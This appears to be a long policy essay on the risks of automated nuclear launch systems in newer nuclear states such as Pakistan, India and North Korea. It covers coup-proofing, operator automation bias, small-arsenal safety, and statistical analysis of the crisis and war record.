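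In Pakistan the army would probably both write the automated system's rules and check them. Sagan finds "better now than later" reasoning in two episodes there. In autumn 1962 senior officers urged President Ayub Khan, who led a military government, to attack India while its army was busy fighting China, but he did not. Three years later his government went to war to try to take Kashmir before an expected Indian military build-up.

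Both episodes are weak evidence of what Pakistani officers would do now that India could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They happened decades before Pakistan had the bomb, and in 1962 a soldier turned the idea down. But the worry about a stronger India remains, and officers who expect India's advantage to grow might choose a more sensitive trigger without deciding to strike first.

North Korea differs because its army answers to one man. Sagan warned that rulers with an extreme fear of coups design defence policy to protect themselves instead of the nation. So a North Korean trigger might depend on Kim's safety, as the 2022 law seems to. Kim could order a safer design, but probably only if an engineer dared to tell him the trigger was too sensitive.

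Outsiders can do little to change military habits or civilian control in these states. Sagan thought the United States should encourage civilian control in new nuclear states, but he expected such efforts to work best "precisely where they are least needed". He expected that strong armies would not give up their influence, and that unpopular civilian rulers would not create a competent, independent officer corps that might replace them.

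### Coup-proofing

Coup-proofing means organising the armed forces so that they are less able to overthrow the ruler, even if they fight less well as a result. Rulers do it by promoting loyal officers over able ones and setting up rival forces that can check each other. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that officers secretly opposed to the regime could disobey a launch order, which is partly why such rulers might want fewer people involved in a launch.

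The same fears could turn a ruler against automation. Horowitz acknowledges that autocrats may at first be wary of AI because they want to keep decisions about force for themselves. He also notes that using AI to centralise control conflicts with the practice of dividing power between rival forces. If a few loyal technicians could operate the whole arsenal, the ruler would depend heavily on them, and the people who program and repair the system could still plot against him.

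A coup might also trigger the system. Plotters often try to cut the ruler's communications, and a machine that followed the loose wording of North Korea's 2022 law could mistake this for a foreign attack on the command system. Perimeter's requirement that a nuclear explosion be detected before launch would prevent that error. But a ruler might not want this safeguard if he hoped the danger of an accidental launch would deter plotters.

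Leaders who fear coups may still give subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons, though some optimists have argued that they never would. Saddam Hussein feared coups, yet his orders of 1990–91 gave advance authority to senior commanders in the Special Security Organization, a service separate from the regular army. A distrustful ruler can therefore rely on a few trusted people instead of building an automated system. Kim's power to delegate to a hand-picked command resembles this pattern more than it resembles Perimeter.

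### Operators who trust the machine

Keeping people in charge of the launch is useful only if they are willing to doubt the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews had the final decision to fire, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The aircraft were the British Tornado that the Patriot's computer had mistaken for a missile and a US Navy fighter.

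Horowitz and colleagues quote Army researchers who found "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot operators, and a culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, add that the Army's normal practice favoured the automated settings. The operators had therefore learned to defer to the computer before they faced a hard case. The Army has since trained crews on similar scenarios, so it is possible to change the habit.

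Experiments have found the same tendency. In a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people performed a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed problems it had not pointed out, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An early-warning officer who accepted a false alarm while the radar screen was empty would be making a similar mistake.

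Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 from each of nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten harder rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or entirely obscured aircraft.

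After each answer, participants usually received advice from a source described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The source was also described, at random, as either having "extensive testing and training" or still being in training. The advice could be right or wrong, and participants could then change their answer. In control rounds, they received no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser would have disagreed with them about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of those cases. They followed a well-trained human more often than a well-trained AI, but preferred an AI to a human when both were still in training.

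Experience with AI had a nonlinear effect on how often people would change their answer on an AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated this for each level of an index that combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it.

| Background in AI | Chance of changing an answer on AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 per cent |
| Middling (the peak) | 25 per cent |
| Highest | 16 per cent |

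Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most overconfident about it, because they don't yet know its limits. If so, a short course on a new warning system could make its operators trust it more than they would with no course. But the differences are modest, and the results for the most knowledgeable people come from few participants. Only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

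The experiment also measured how often people changed their answers, which is not always an error. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. The best evidence of automation bias would be how often people dropped a correct answer for a wrong one, which the overall rate of switching does not show.

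The nine countries were the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. They include all of the first five nuclear powers and none of the new ones. In Russia and China, the study surveyed only urban adults. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but a North Korean officer who could go to prison for ignoring a warning is under pressure that a survey can't reproduce. The study supports concern about automation bias in general, but it doesn't show whether Pakistani or Indian officers are more or less prone to it than American ones.

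### Officers who want to keep control

Armed forces want to control their own weapons, which could keep launch decisions from being automated. People can also be too sceptical of machines. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people often preferred a human forecaster even after seeing an algorithm do better. After seeing a mistake, people also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human.

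Evidence of similar scepticism in the military is disputed. A survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that the controllers who direct air strikes from the ground tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, because they thought pilots on board had more at stake. Other military personnel replied that troops were learning to trust drones.

Even a military's strong attachment to control does not guarantee safety. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there partly because the US Strategic Air Command wanted its own way to check for an attack. The officers who rigged their missiles at Malmstrom in 1962 also wanted more control. Such officers want to keep their own power to act, so they might not object to a machine that helped them act faster.

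Officers will probably resist automation most when a system can launch without them and they have enough power to block it. Pakistan's officers have that power because the army runs the weapons. Indian officers have less political power, but their civilian leaders have publicly promised human control too. North Korean officers could object to an automated system only by telling Kim that he should trust them more.

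Automation bias should be strongest where a machine gives advice and people have very little time. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched more often in the harder rounds, though only by about three and a half percentage points. An army could therefore reject automatic launch and still adopt a warning system that its crews almost never question. This would satisfy officers who wanted to keep control and governments that had promised it. The Patriot crews' right to hold fire presumably satisfied the US Army in the same way.

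Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to start too high, fall too low after disappointments and accidents, and settle nearer the right level as people gain experience. A secretive state may go through these stages slowly. If only one crew sees a warning program fail, and their commander punishes them for reporting it, everyone else will go on trusting the program.

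## Does having few weapons make up for inexperience?

A small arsenal makes up for a lot of inexperience as long as the warheads stay in storage, because there are fewer weapons to drop or lose and a government can keep them disassembled. Automated launch removes most of this advantage. It needs assembled weapons, and a computer controlling fifty missiles can mistake an earthquake for a nuclear strike just as easily as one controlling five thousand.

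### The case for small forces

Jordan Seng argued in "Less Is More" (1997) that minor nuclear states have advantages in command and control that the superpowers lacked. A force of a few dozen weapons needs few storage sites and few people to handle the warheads. Its procedures can be simple, and its leaders can supervise it closely instead of working through many layers of command.

Optimists like Seng also deny that a country with a small force has to be hasty in using it. As Arceneaux (2019) explains in *Beyond the Rubicon*, a dissertation on nuclear command, they think simple concealment is enough to protect the weapons. A government that is confident its weapons are well hidden has less reason to let distant officers decide when to fire.

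David Karl defended small forces in a 1996–97 article, "Proliferation Pessimism and Emerging Nuclear Powers". Like Seng, he stressed that new nuclear states often kept their weapons de-mated, a practice that prevents bombers from crashing with warheads aboard.

Karl (1996), in *Does nuclear proliferation really matter*, studied two neglected rivalries to widen the evidence, one between China and the Soviet Union and the other between India and Pakistan. According to Knopf, Karl considered them good tests because Chinese and Soviet troops fought along the Ussuri River in 1969, so pessimistic predictions about proliferation should have held there, while South Asia was one of the least likely places for optimistic ones to hold. In the crises Karl examined, neither rivalry led to full-scale war between nuclear-armed opponents. This is better evidence about deterrence than about accidents, since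 a warhead store can be badly run without causing a war.

Sagan agreed with Seng and Karl on this point, and wanted the United States and Russia to adopt separate storage too. In his book with Waltz, he compared the superpowers' Cold War experience to "walking across thin ice", and didn't think it was safe for others just because two countries had done it once. He and his critics largely agreed on what makes an arsenal safe, but disagreed about whether a frightened government would keep its arsenal that way.

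### Feaver's replies

Peter Feaver replied to Seng's article in the same issue of the journal *Security Studies*. *Neooptimists and the enduring problem of nuclear proliferation* (Feaver, 1997) made three main objections, according to Arceneaux's summary. New nuclear states would probably have technical trouble building command systems. Their confrontations would probably produce near misses, as those between the Americans and Soviets had. And some of these states would be in much more danger than others, so a reassuring generalisation could hide the worst cases.

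Feaver also doubted that governments with small arsenals would feel secure. He cited Israel's attacks on Egypt and Iraq, and the American war against Iraq, as evidence that countries do attack emerging nuclear powers and states trying to become them. He had earlier used the term "time-urgency" for how strongly a state believes that its weapons must be ready for rapid use. The pressure to keep weapons ready is greatest in a state with few weapons, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy. A small arsenal is easier to guard, but it also gives the government a reason to take weapons out of storage.

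Karl had emphasised that nobody had carried out the preventive strikes pessimists feared. Feaver replied, in a passage Knopf quotes, that the evidence made such strikes unlikely but "does not admit of an assessment that rules them out entirely".

Seng's argument is convincing in ordinary times, when a small staff looks after a few locked stores, but Feaver's is more convincing in a crisis, when the government has to decide whether to leave them locked. As Arceneaux complains, however, both sides relied mainly on deduction and seldom tested their claims against detailed evidence from the newer nuclear states.

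### Eight small arsenals, three kinds of control

Feaver returned to the question with Giles David Arceneaux in a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, edited by Narang and Sagan (2022). They compared all eight countries that have built and independently controlled nuclear arsenals, other than the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

Arceneaux and Feaver asked when military officers become physically able to launch nuclear weapons, whether or not they have permission. Some officers must eventually have that ability, or the weapons are useless. Under what the researchers call delegative control, officers have it even in peacetime. Under conditional control they get it early in a crisis, and under assertive control only late in one.

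| State | When officers become able to launch | Are warheads kept apart in peacetime? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | They always are | No |
| France | They always were in the Cold War; less clear since | Not on submarines |
| China | Late in a crisis | Historically yes |
| Israel | Late in a crisis | Probably, except perhaps on submarines |
| South Africa, until it disarmed | Late in a crisis | Yes |
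| India | Late in a crisis | Historically yes, but less so now |
| Pakistan | Early in a crisis | Yes |
| North Korea | Probably early in a crisis | Apparently yes |

These arsenals were all small by Cold War standards, yet the eight states used all three kinds of control. So having few weapons doesn't by itself lead a government to keep tight control of them. Arceneaux and Feaver found that the threat of defeat by a stronger conventional army mattered more. Pakistan, North Korea and Cold War France all faced that threat, and none waited until late in a crisis to give officers usable weapons.

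South Africa came closest to Seng's ideal. It had six bombs and stored each in two halves, in separate vaults. To release them, the president had to send orders to two ministers, who passed codes down parallel chains of command. Each bomb also had a mechanical lock. But South Africa faced no major external threat while it had the bombs, so it didn't need to be able to use them quickly.

Pakistan can't be as relaxed, because the Indian army is next door. In peacetime it keeps the nuclear cores apart from the detonators, but technical teams at the bases can probably bypass its code locks in a crisis. Arceneaux and Feaver warn that India might see Pakistan assembling and dispersing its weapons as preparation for an attack. Pakistan's officers would also gain influence just as its politicians might be trying to calm the crisis. Inexperience would matter most at this point, because crews would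 be handling real warheads in a hurry after practising mostly without them.

The chapter's conclusion is mixed. None of the eight states had used a nuclear weapon by accident or without authorization, which supports the optimists. But several had given officers the ability to launch, either early on or at all times, as the pessimists had feared.

### Counting weapons and counting triggers

Some invented figures show how much inexperience a small arsenal could make up for. Suppose a large, experienced nuclear state has 5,000 weapons, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a serious accident in storage or transport. The state can expect one accident every 20 years. A new state with 50 weapons could expect the same number of accidents if its risk per weapon were a hundred times as high. If its risk per weapon were ten times as high, it could expect one accident every 200 years.

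That is a generous allowance, but it assumes that accidents depend on the number of weapons. They may depend more on how often crews move the weapons. If the large state moves each weapon once every five years, it makes 1,000 moves a year. If the small state moves each of its 50 weapons by truck every two weeks, it makes 1,300. The small state would then have more accidents even if its crews were just as careful.

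In another chapter of the book edited by Narang and Sagan, Christopher Clary expects states that fear a disarming strike to want more hiding places than they have warheads, and to want to scatter their weapons quickly in a crisis, by road, at sea and to unfamiliar airfields. Extra storage sheds are fairly cheap to build, but each one adds a place where an intruder or a disloyal guard could reach a weapon. A state that disperses its weapons this way gives up some of the simplicity that Seng admired.

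An automated launch system adds a different kind of accident, a false trigger, in which the system registers an attack that hasn't happened. Suppose the experienced state's system would do this once in 1,000 years, and that the new state is again ten times as accident-prone.

| | Experienced state | New state | New state after halving its arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 5,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Average time between accidents with single weapons | 20 years | 200 years | 400 years |
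| Average time between false triggers | 1,000 years | 100 years | 100 years |

Halving the number of weapons makes accidents with individual weapons rarer but doesn't make false triggers less likely. False triggers come from the sensors, the communication links and the rule that interprets their signals, and a state needs one set of these however many missiles it has. A smaller force does simplify the part of the system that sends orders to launchers, so that part should have fewer unexpected interactions. But if the system misclassified an earthquake as an attack, the error would occur before it sent any orders.

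Dividing the force among several systems could make false triggers more frequent. If the new state gave five separate systems ten missiles each, and each system had a false trigger once a century, the state would have one every 20 years on average.

A false trigger is also more dangerous than a dropped warhead, because it could start a nuclear war, whereas a dropped warhead will probably scatter plutonium at worst. In this example, the new state has a lower risk of dropping a warhead than the experienced one but ten times the risk of a false trigger. Its small arsenal would limit the damage from a mistaken launch, but 25 warheads could still destroy several cities, and the enemy could retaliate on any scale it chose.

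### What a launch machine needs

When warheads are stored separately from missiles, custodians must accept an order and release the warheads, drivers must deliver them, and technicians must fit them to the missiles. Any of these people can ask about an order that seems strange.

Assembling the weapons also takes time. Suppose that in every ten minutes after a false alarm, there is an even chance that someone discovers the mistake. If assembly takes two hours, only about one false alarm in 4,000 will last long enough to cause a launch. A machine that fires after ten minutes would act on half of all false alarms.

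Arceneaux (2021) points out in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that the same delay is dangerous if the attack is real, because an enemy may destroy disassembled weapons before anyone can use them.

Fully automatic launch rules out storing warheads separately from missiles, because a computer cannot put the two together. The government has to assemble the weapons before it switches the system on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) notes in a paper on regional nuclear powers that even advanced code locks only delay the use of a weapon. For automatic launch, the computer would need to hold the code, or engineers would have to leave the lock open. The lock would then no longer prevent the computer from launching by mistake, though it might still stop a thief.

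With partial automation, the warheads could stay in storage. A machine like the Soviet Perimeter might only transfer launch authority to surviving officers. They would then have to collect and fit the warheads, and could stop if they learned that the prime minister was alive. This would be much safer than automatic launch. But a state that can wait several hours to assemble its weapons can probably wait for a successor to take charge, so the machine would add little.

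A state that expects an attack on its warhead stores is more likely to want automatic launch, and also has the strongest reason to move its warheads out of storage early. Pakistan and probably North Korea already plan to assemble weapons as a crisis develops. Decades of safe peacetime storage are therefore weak evidence of how safe their weapons would be while an automatic launch system was running.

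### Submarines and canisters

Separate storage is already becoming less common, even without automation. Clary writes that many nuclear states first kept their weapons disassembled or de-mated, then decided that being ready was worth the loss of safety and control. Narang and Sagan recall that the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that greater alertness, dispersal and mobility would help deter a deliberate attack but raise the risk of an unintended war.

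India is the clearest case among the new nuclear states. Until at least the mid-2000s, its atomic energy department held the nuclear cores, while its defence research organisation held the detonators and other parts. India now relies more on missiles in sealed canisters. Arceneaux and Feaver say these missiles have the warhead already fitted, so they think physical separation may be becoming a weaker part of India's control over its weapons. India probably still has electronic locks on its weapons, with codes held centrally, so a crew with a complete missile may not be able to arm it.

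Submarines make it even harder to store warheads separately from missiles. A crew on patrol can't come home to collect warheads, so a submarine meant to retaliate has to carry complete weapons. India now has submarines armed with ballistic missiles, and Pakistan has tested the Babur-3, a cruise missile launched from underwater. Pakistan would have to give up separate storage for any nuclear missiles it sent on patrol.

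Once the warhead is on the missile, a government that wants automatic launch has much less left to change. It needs a way to send the order and unlock the weapon, which mostly involves communications and software. Submarines reduce the temptation to automate launch because they are hard to find and can wait to fire. Missiles in canisters on trucks are more worrying because they are ready to fire and an enemy may still hope to destroy them on the ground.

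### Britain, France and the letters of last resort

Britain and France help to separate the effect of size from the effect of experience, because both have small arsenals and have had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years. Both keep submarines at sea with warheads already fitted to their missiles, which suggests that having a small arsenal is not enough to make a country store its warheads and missiles separately.

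Britain has also done without the electronic locks that the United States uses. The Royal Air Force's bombs didn't have them, and the BBC reported in 2007 that bicycle locks had protected the bombs instead. The Royal Navy's missiles don't have electronic locks either. According to Arceneaux and Feaver, the armed forces successfully resisted the devices. Britain thus depends almost entirely on the professionalism of its crews to prevent an unauthorised launch. This seems to have worked, but a new nuclear state can't count on having equally professional crews.

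Long experience and small numbers haven't prevented every accident. In February 2009, the British submarine HMS Vanguard and the French submarine Le Triomphant, each built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. Nobody was hurt, and both returned to port. Each country had only four such submarines, but secrecy about their patrols made it harder to keep them apart.

Arceneaux and Feaver add that Britain apparently kept its arrangements after the Soviet threat that helped justify them had gone, and that France probably did too. They suspect bureaucratic inertia was the reason. A government might likewise build an automated system when it feels threatened and keep running it after the threat has faded.

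The British prime minister's instructions to submarine commanders, known as letters of last resort, deal with the same problem as automated retaliation. All four submarines carry the same letter in a safe, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A commander who has lost contact with the government must make a series of checks before opening the safe. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

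This procedure, like an automated launch system, treats silence as evidence that the government may be gone. But a commander can spend days listening for other signs that the government survives, and need not hurry while the submarine stays hidden. The crew would also have to cooperate in a launch. Having few weapons helps here because a force with four submarines needs only four letters.

Pakistan or North Korea could write such letters now, at almost no cost. But the letters would be harder to use safely on land, because an officer with a truck-mounted missile might have to open the envelope within an hour, while enemy aircraft were looking for the truck.

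## What does the record of new nuclear states prove?

As far as anyone knows, no new nuclear state has launched a nuclear weapon at an enemy, by accident or on purpose. This record rules out a very high risk of accidental launch, but it is too short to show that the risk is low. It is also weak evidence about automated command, because people seem to have made all the launch decisions.

The record is at least likely to be accurate, because a government could hardly hide a nuclear strike on another country.

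### Counting state-years

A state-year is one year in which one country has nuclear weapons. The total for the new nuclear states depends on the starting date used for each country.

| State | Years counted | State-years |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1967 to 2026 | 59 |
| India | 1998 to 2026 | 28 |
| Pakistan | 1998 to 2026 | 28 |
| North Korea | 2006 to 2026 | 20 |
| South Africa | 1982 to 1990 | 8 |
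| Total | | 143 |

The South African dates come from a post on the political science site Good Authority. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) also starts North Korea's count in 2006, but it starts India's in 1988 and Pakistan's in 1990, before either country declared itself a nuclear power. Those dates would raise the total to 161.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on each state's yearly risk of an accidental launch: 2.1 per cent for 143 state-years without one, and 1.9 per cent for 161. If the four states that still have weapons each ran a yearly risk of 2 per cent for 20 years, the chance of at least one accidental launch would be 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80 per cent.

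| Risk of accidental launch, per state per year | Chance of a clean record over 143 state-years | Chance of at least one launch by four states in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 6 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 49 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 87 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 99 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

The record is fairly good evidence against the top row, but it hardly distinguishes between the others. Someone who initially thought risks of 0.5 per cent and 0.01 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by about two to one, because a clean record is about twice as likely under it. That is a modest shift for so many years of evidence, and the two figures imply very different risks over the next 20 years.

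The calculation also treats all state-years as equally dangerous, which favours the optimistic view. Israel accounts for 41 per cent of the total, and South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour and kept its bombs disassembled. Most of the danger is probably in crises, and India and Pakistan have had five serious ones since their 1998 tests (in 1999, 2001–02, 2008, 2019 and 2025). A record of five crises without a launch is consistent with a risk of up to 45 per cent per crisis.

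The record also does not show whether new nuclear states are more dangerous than old ones. Neither group has launched a nuclear weapon at anyone by accident. The upper bound on the annual risk is lower for the first five states, at 0.8 per cent, but only because they have had the weapons for longer, about 360 state-years in total. If their true risk were 0.1 per cent a year and the new states' risk were ten times as high, the new states would still have had about a one in four chance of no accidental launches.

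### Wars between nuclear states

Because accidental launches are so rare, researchers have mostly studied wars and smaller military disputes. These studies are about deterrence, so they can't show how safely a state handles its warheads. But they may show how often new nuclear states get into the kind of crisis in which a government would switch on an automated launch system.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of countries year by year. He found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both countries have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars are more likely when only one has them. He also found support for the stability-instability paradox, the idea that two states that don't expect a nuclear war feel freer to fight small conflicts. Both optimists and pessimists could therefore cite some of his results.

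The finding about war depends on little data. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) reports no wars in 805 yearly observations of pairs in which both countries had nuclear weapons, and 62 wars in about 454,800 observations of all other pairs. At the other pairs' rate, 805 observations would produce an average of about 0.1 wars, so there would be a 90 per cent chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

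When a category contains no wars, ordinary regression can produce an almost arbitrarily large estimate of its effect. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, say earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that these pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and were no more or less prone to lower-level conflict.

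In its simplest form, their correction adds half a case to every category, so it treats the nuclear pairs as having fought half a war. Beiser-McGrath shows that this makes war between nuclear states look more common than war between other states. He puts it at six times as common, using rounded rates, but his counts give about four and a half times. The same count of zero wars therefore makes nuclear weapons look strongly pacifying under one method and dangerous under another.

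The count of zero wars within nuclear pairs is debatable because, according to Bailo and Goldsmith, the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Counting it as one war in the 805 observations would give nuclear pairs about nine times the war rate of other pairs.

Most of the other pairs of countries had nothing to fight about, so we can't conclude that nuclear weapons cause wars. Bailo and Goldsmith point out that in this kind of analysis Botswana and Costa Rica count as much as India and Pakistan. Nuclear pairs vary too. Of the 44 in their data, 25 had no conflict, and some of those, such as Britain and France, were allies.

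Bailo and Goldsmith studied three rivalries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they built an artificial pair from a weighted mix of other pairs whose conflicts had followed a similar pattern before both rivals had nuclear weapons. They then checked whether the real rivals fought more than the artificial pair afterwards. They measured conflict by combining the level of hostility with the number of deaths, using data from 1954 to 2010.

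India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial counterpart, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. China and India didn't, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although the data cover only a few years after North Korea's first test. Comparing each pair with an artificial counterpart is much fairer than comparing India and Pakistan with Botswana and Costa Rica, but three cases with different histories can't establish a general law about new nuclear states.

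Two other studies suggest that a count of open wars misses part of the danger. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If that is right, an automated system that made retaliation more certain might, by reducing that incentive, lead to more conventional fighting and so be switched on more often.

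Even a long peace between nuclear states needn't be due to the weapons. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, calls the absence of war between the superpowers "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to explain it. For instance, the superpowers remembered the Second World War and could get most of what they wanted without fighting.

### Does experience make a difference?

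*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz, 2009) comes closest to testing whether newness matters. Horowitz used several statistical models and some case studies to examine how the length of time a state had possessed nuclear weapons affected its military disputes. States that had just acquired them were significantly more likely to respond to a military challenge with one of their own, and their opponents were more likely to do the same when challenged by them. Both effects reversed as states possessed the weapons for longer.

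Horowitz's result supports Waltz's view that states need time to learn to live with nuclear weapons, and also the pessimists' view that the early years are dangerous. But a state that answers a challenge may be acting deliberately. The result shows that its crews have more occasions when a mistake would matter, but not that they make more mistakes.

Other studies find less sign of early trouble. The Good Authority post compared each country's yearly rate of disputes before and after it got the bomb, using data up to 2001. The rate fell for India, Israel and Pakistan, as it did for Britain, France and China. It rose for South Africa and the Soviet Union, but the Soviet rate before the bomb covers only 1945 to 1948. A statistical model with controls estimated about half a dispute fewer per year for a state with nuclear weapons, but the post advised readers not to rely much on this result.

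Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, also found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to start military disputes, and were less often involved in them. The underlying paper, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and attributed their evidence of greater aggression partly to their use of every pair of countries in the world, a practice that Bailo and Goldsmith also criticise.

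*Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states showed more restraint in turning to violence, but nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises happened. States with a nuclear weapons *programme* had more crises, which suggests that some of the danger comes before a country has a usable bomb.

Averages like these can hide an early dangerous period. Pakistan could have had fewer disputes over several decades and still have been most reckless in the first two years, when it sent troops to Kargil. Horowitz's result is the most relevant here because he looked for a change over time and the other studies mostly didn't, but it rests on the early years of only nine or ten countries.

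### The crises of 1999, 2019 and 2025

India and Pakistan have fought each other more than any other pair of nuclear states, and optimists and pessimists both cite their crises as evidence.

In the Kargil War, India drove the Pakistani troops back but kept its own forces on its side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly argues in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* that nuclear weapons were critical in keeping this crisis and the one in 2001–02 from becoming full-scale wars. He doubts that India held back to please foreign governments, since the Indian public was angry, an election was coming and the government had few qualms about using force.

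The political scientist S. Paul Kapur believes that nuclear weapons made Pakistan bolder, and that India held back mainly out of concern for world opinion. His evidence includes the recollection of V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, that political leaders wanted international support. Bailo and Goldsmith compare these accounts and conclude that the available evidence isn't enough to decide between them.

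Ganguly and Kapur could each be half right, because nuclear weapons may have caused both Pakistan's attack and India's caution. Bailo and Goldsmith draw on a model by the political scientist Robert Powell in which fear of nuclear escalation stops India from using its full conventional strength. That restraint lets Pakistan risk a small war it would otherwise lose badly.

The 2019 crisis began when a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India bombed a target inside Pakistan proper, Pakistan carried out its own air raid, and its forces captured an Indian pilot. Pakistan released him two days later, and the fighting stopped. Optimists can argue that both governments looked for a way out and found one quickly.

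Mike Pompeo, who was US secretary of state during the crisis, gave a more alarming account in his 2023 memoir. He wrote that his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan had begun preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike, and that India was considering its own escalation. American diplomats then spent several hours persuading each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Pompeo may have exaggerated his own part, but if his account is roughly right, a false belief about an enemy's nuclear forces lasted for hours without doing harm because diplomats had time to correct it by telephone.

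The May 2025 conflict followed an attack that killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir. India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Pakistani officials tend to credit their nuclear deterrent with stopping India from going further. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi drew the opposite lesson, saying that India would no longer give in to nuclear blackmail.

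Optimists can point out that neither army invaded and that the fighting ended in less than a week. Pessimists can reply that India stayed on its own side of the line in 1999, bombed one target inside Pakistan in 2019, and hit air bases across the country in 2025, when it may also have hit the Kirana Hills by accident. This trend is worrying, but it could mean either that both governments are taking greater risks or that they have learned how far they can safely go, and nobody could tell which unless one of them went too far.

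The Pakistani military also announced during the fighting that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no such meeting had taken place or was planned. A person could read this as a political signal or as confusion and wait for more news.

One of the bases India struck, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division. If Pakistan had had an automated launch system that followed the wording of North Korea's 2022 law, the strike might have triggered it. A system like Perimeter, which waited for a nuclear explosion, should not have reacted. The same four days could therefore have been fairly safe under one launch rule and catastrophic under another, and the actual outcome cannot show this difference.

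### What carries over to automation

No public evidence shows that any new nuclear state has used automated launch, so as far as we know, these states have zero state-years of experience with it. With no trials, the record can't rule out any failure rate, even 100 per cent. Russia's Perimeter system is the closest thing to a record, but it belongs to an older nuclear power, and outsiders don't know how often it has been switched on.

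The human record still shows roughly how often an automated system would be in use, since five serious crises in 28 years is about one every five or six years. If the system had a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch in each crisis, the risk over 20 years would be about 3.5 per cent. If the chance were 10 per cent, the risk would be about 31 per cent. We can't tell from the five crises which figure is closer, because none of them involved such a system.

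The record may even be misleading, because automatic launch would remove some of the safeguards that have prevented accidents, such as keeping warheads in storage and having time to doubt a warning.

### New to the bomb and new to the machine

In 2026 Horowitz wrote again about the effects of experience, this time with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes three stages of trust in a new technology: overconfidence, then too much distrust, and finally calibration, when people's expectations match what the technology can do.

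Horowitz thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because a government might rely on an algorithm to detect attacks, or might take more chances in a crisis. The second stage is also dangerous, because officers might ignore a good program that could have exposed a false warning in time. As an example of such distrust, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loading ones that already worked well.

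He presents this as a simplified model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. Training can reduce overconfidence even in the first stage. A little distrust may also be useful in missile warning, because it makes people less likely to accept a false alarm.

A state new to both nuclear weapons and automation might therefore go through two risky periods at once. This is an inference from Horowitz's two articles, not a claim found in either. According to the 2009 article, the state would be more likely to get into disputes in which both sides respond with force. According to the 2026 article, its officers would be most likely to trust the machine too much. Because these risks would multiply, a state with twice as many serious crises as an experienced one, and three times the chance of a mistaken launch in each, would face six times the total risk.

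The inference fits India, Pakistan and Israel least well, because they have had the bomb for decades and may be past the early period that Horowitz described in 2009. It fits North Korea somewhat better, and would fit a future nuclear state best. A country that acquired its first warheads in the 2030s could buy or copy advanced AI before its officers had been through a nuclear crisis.

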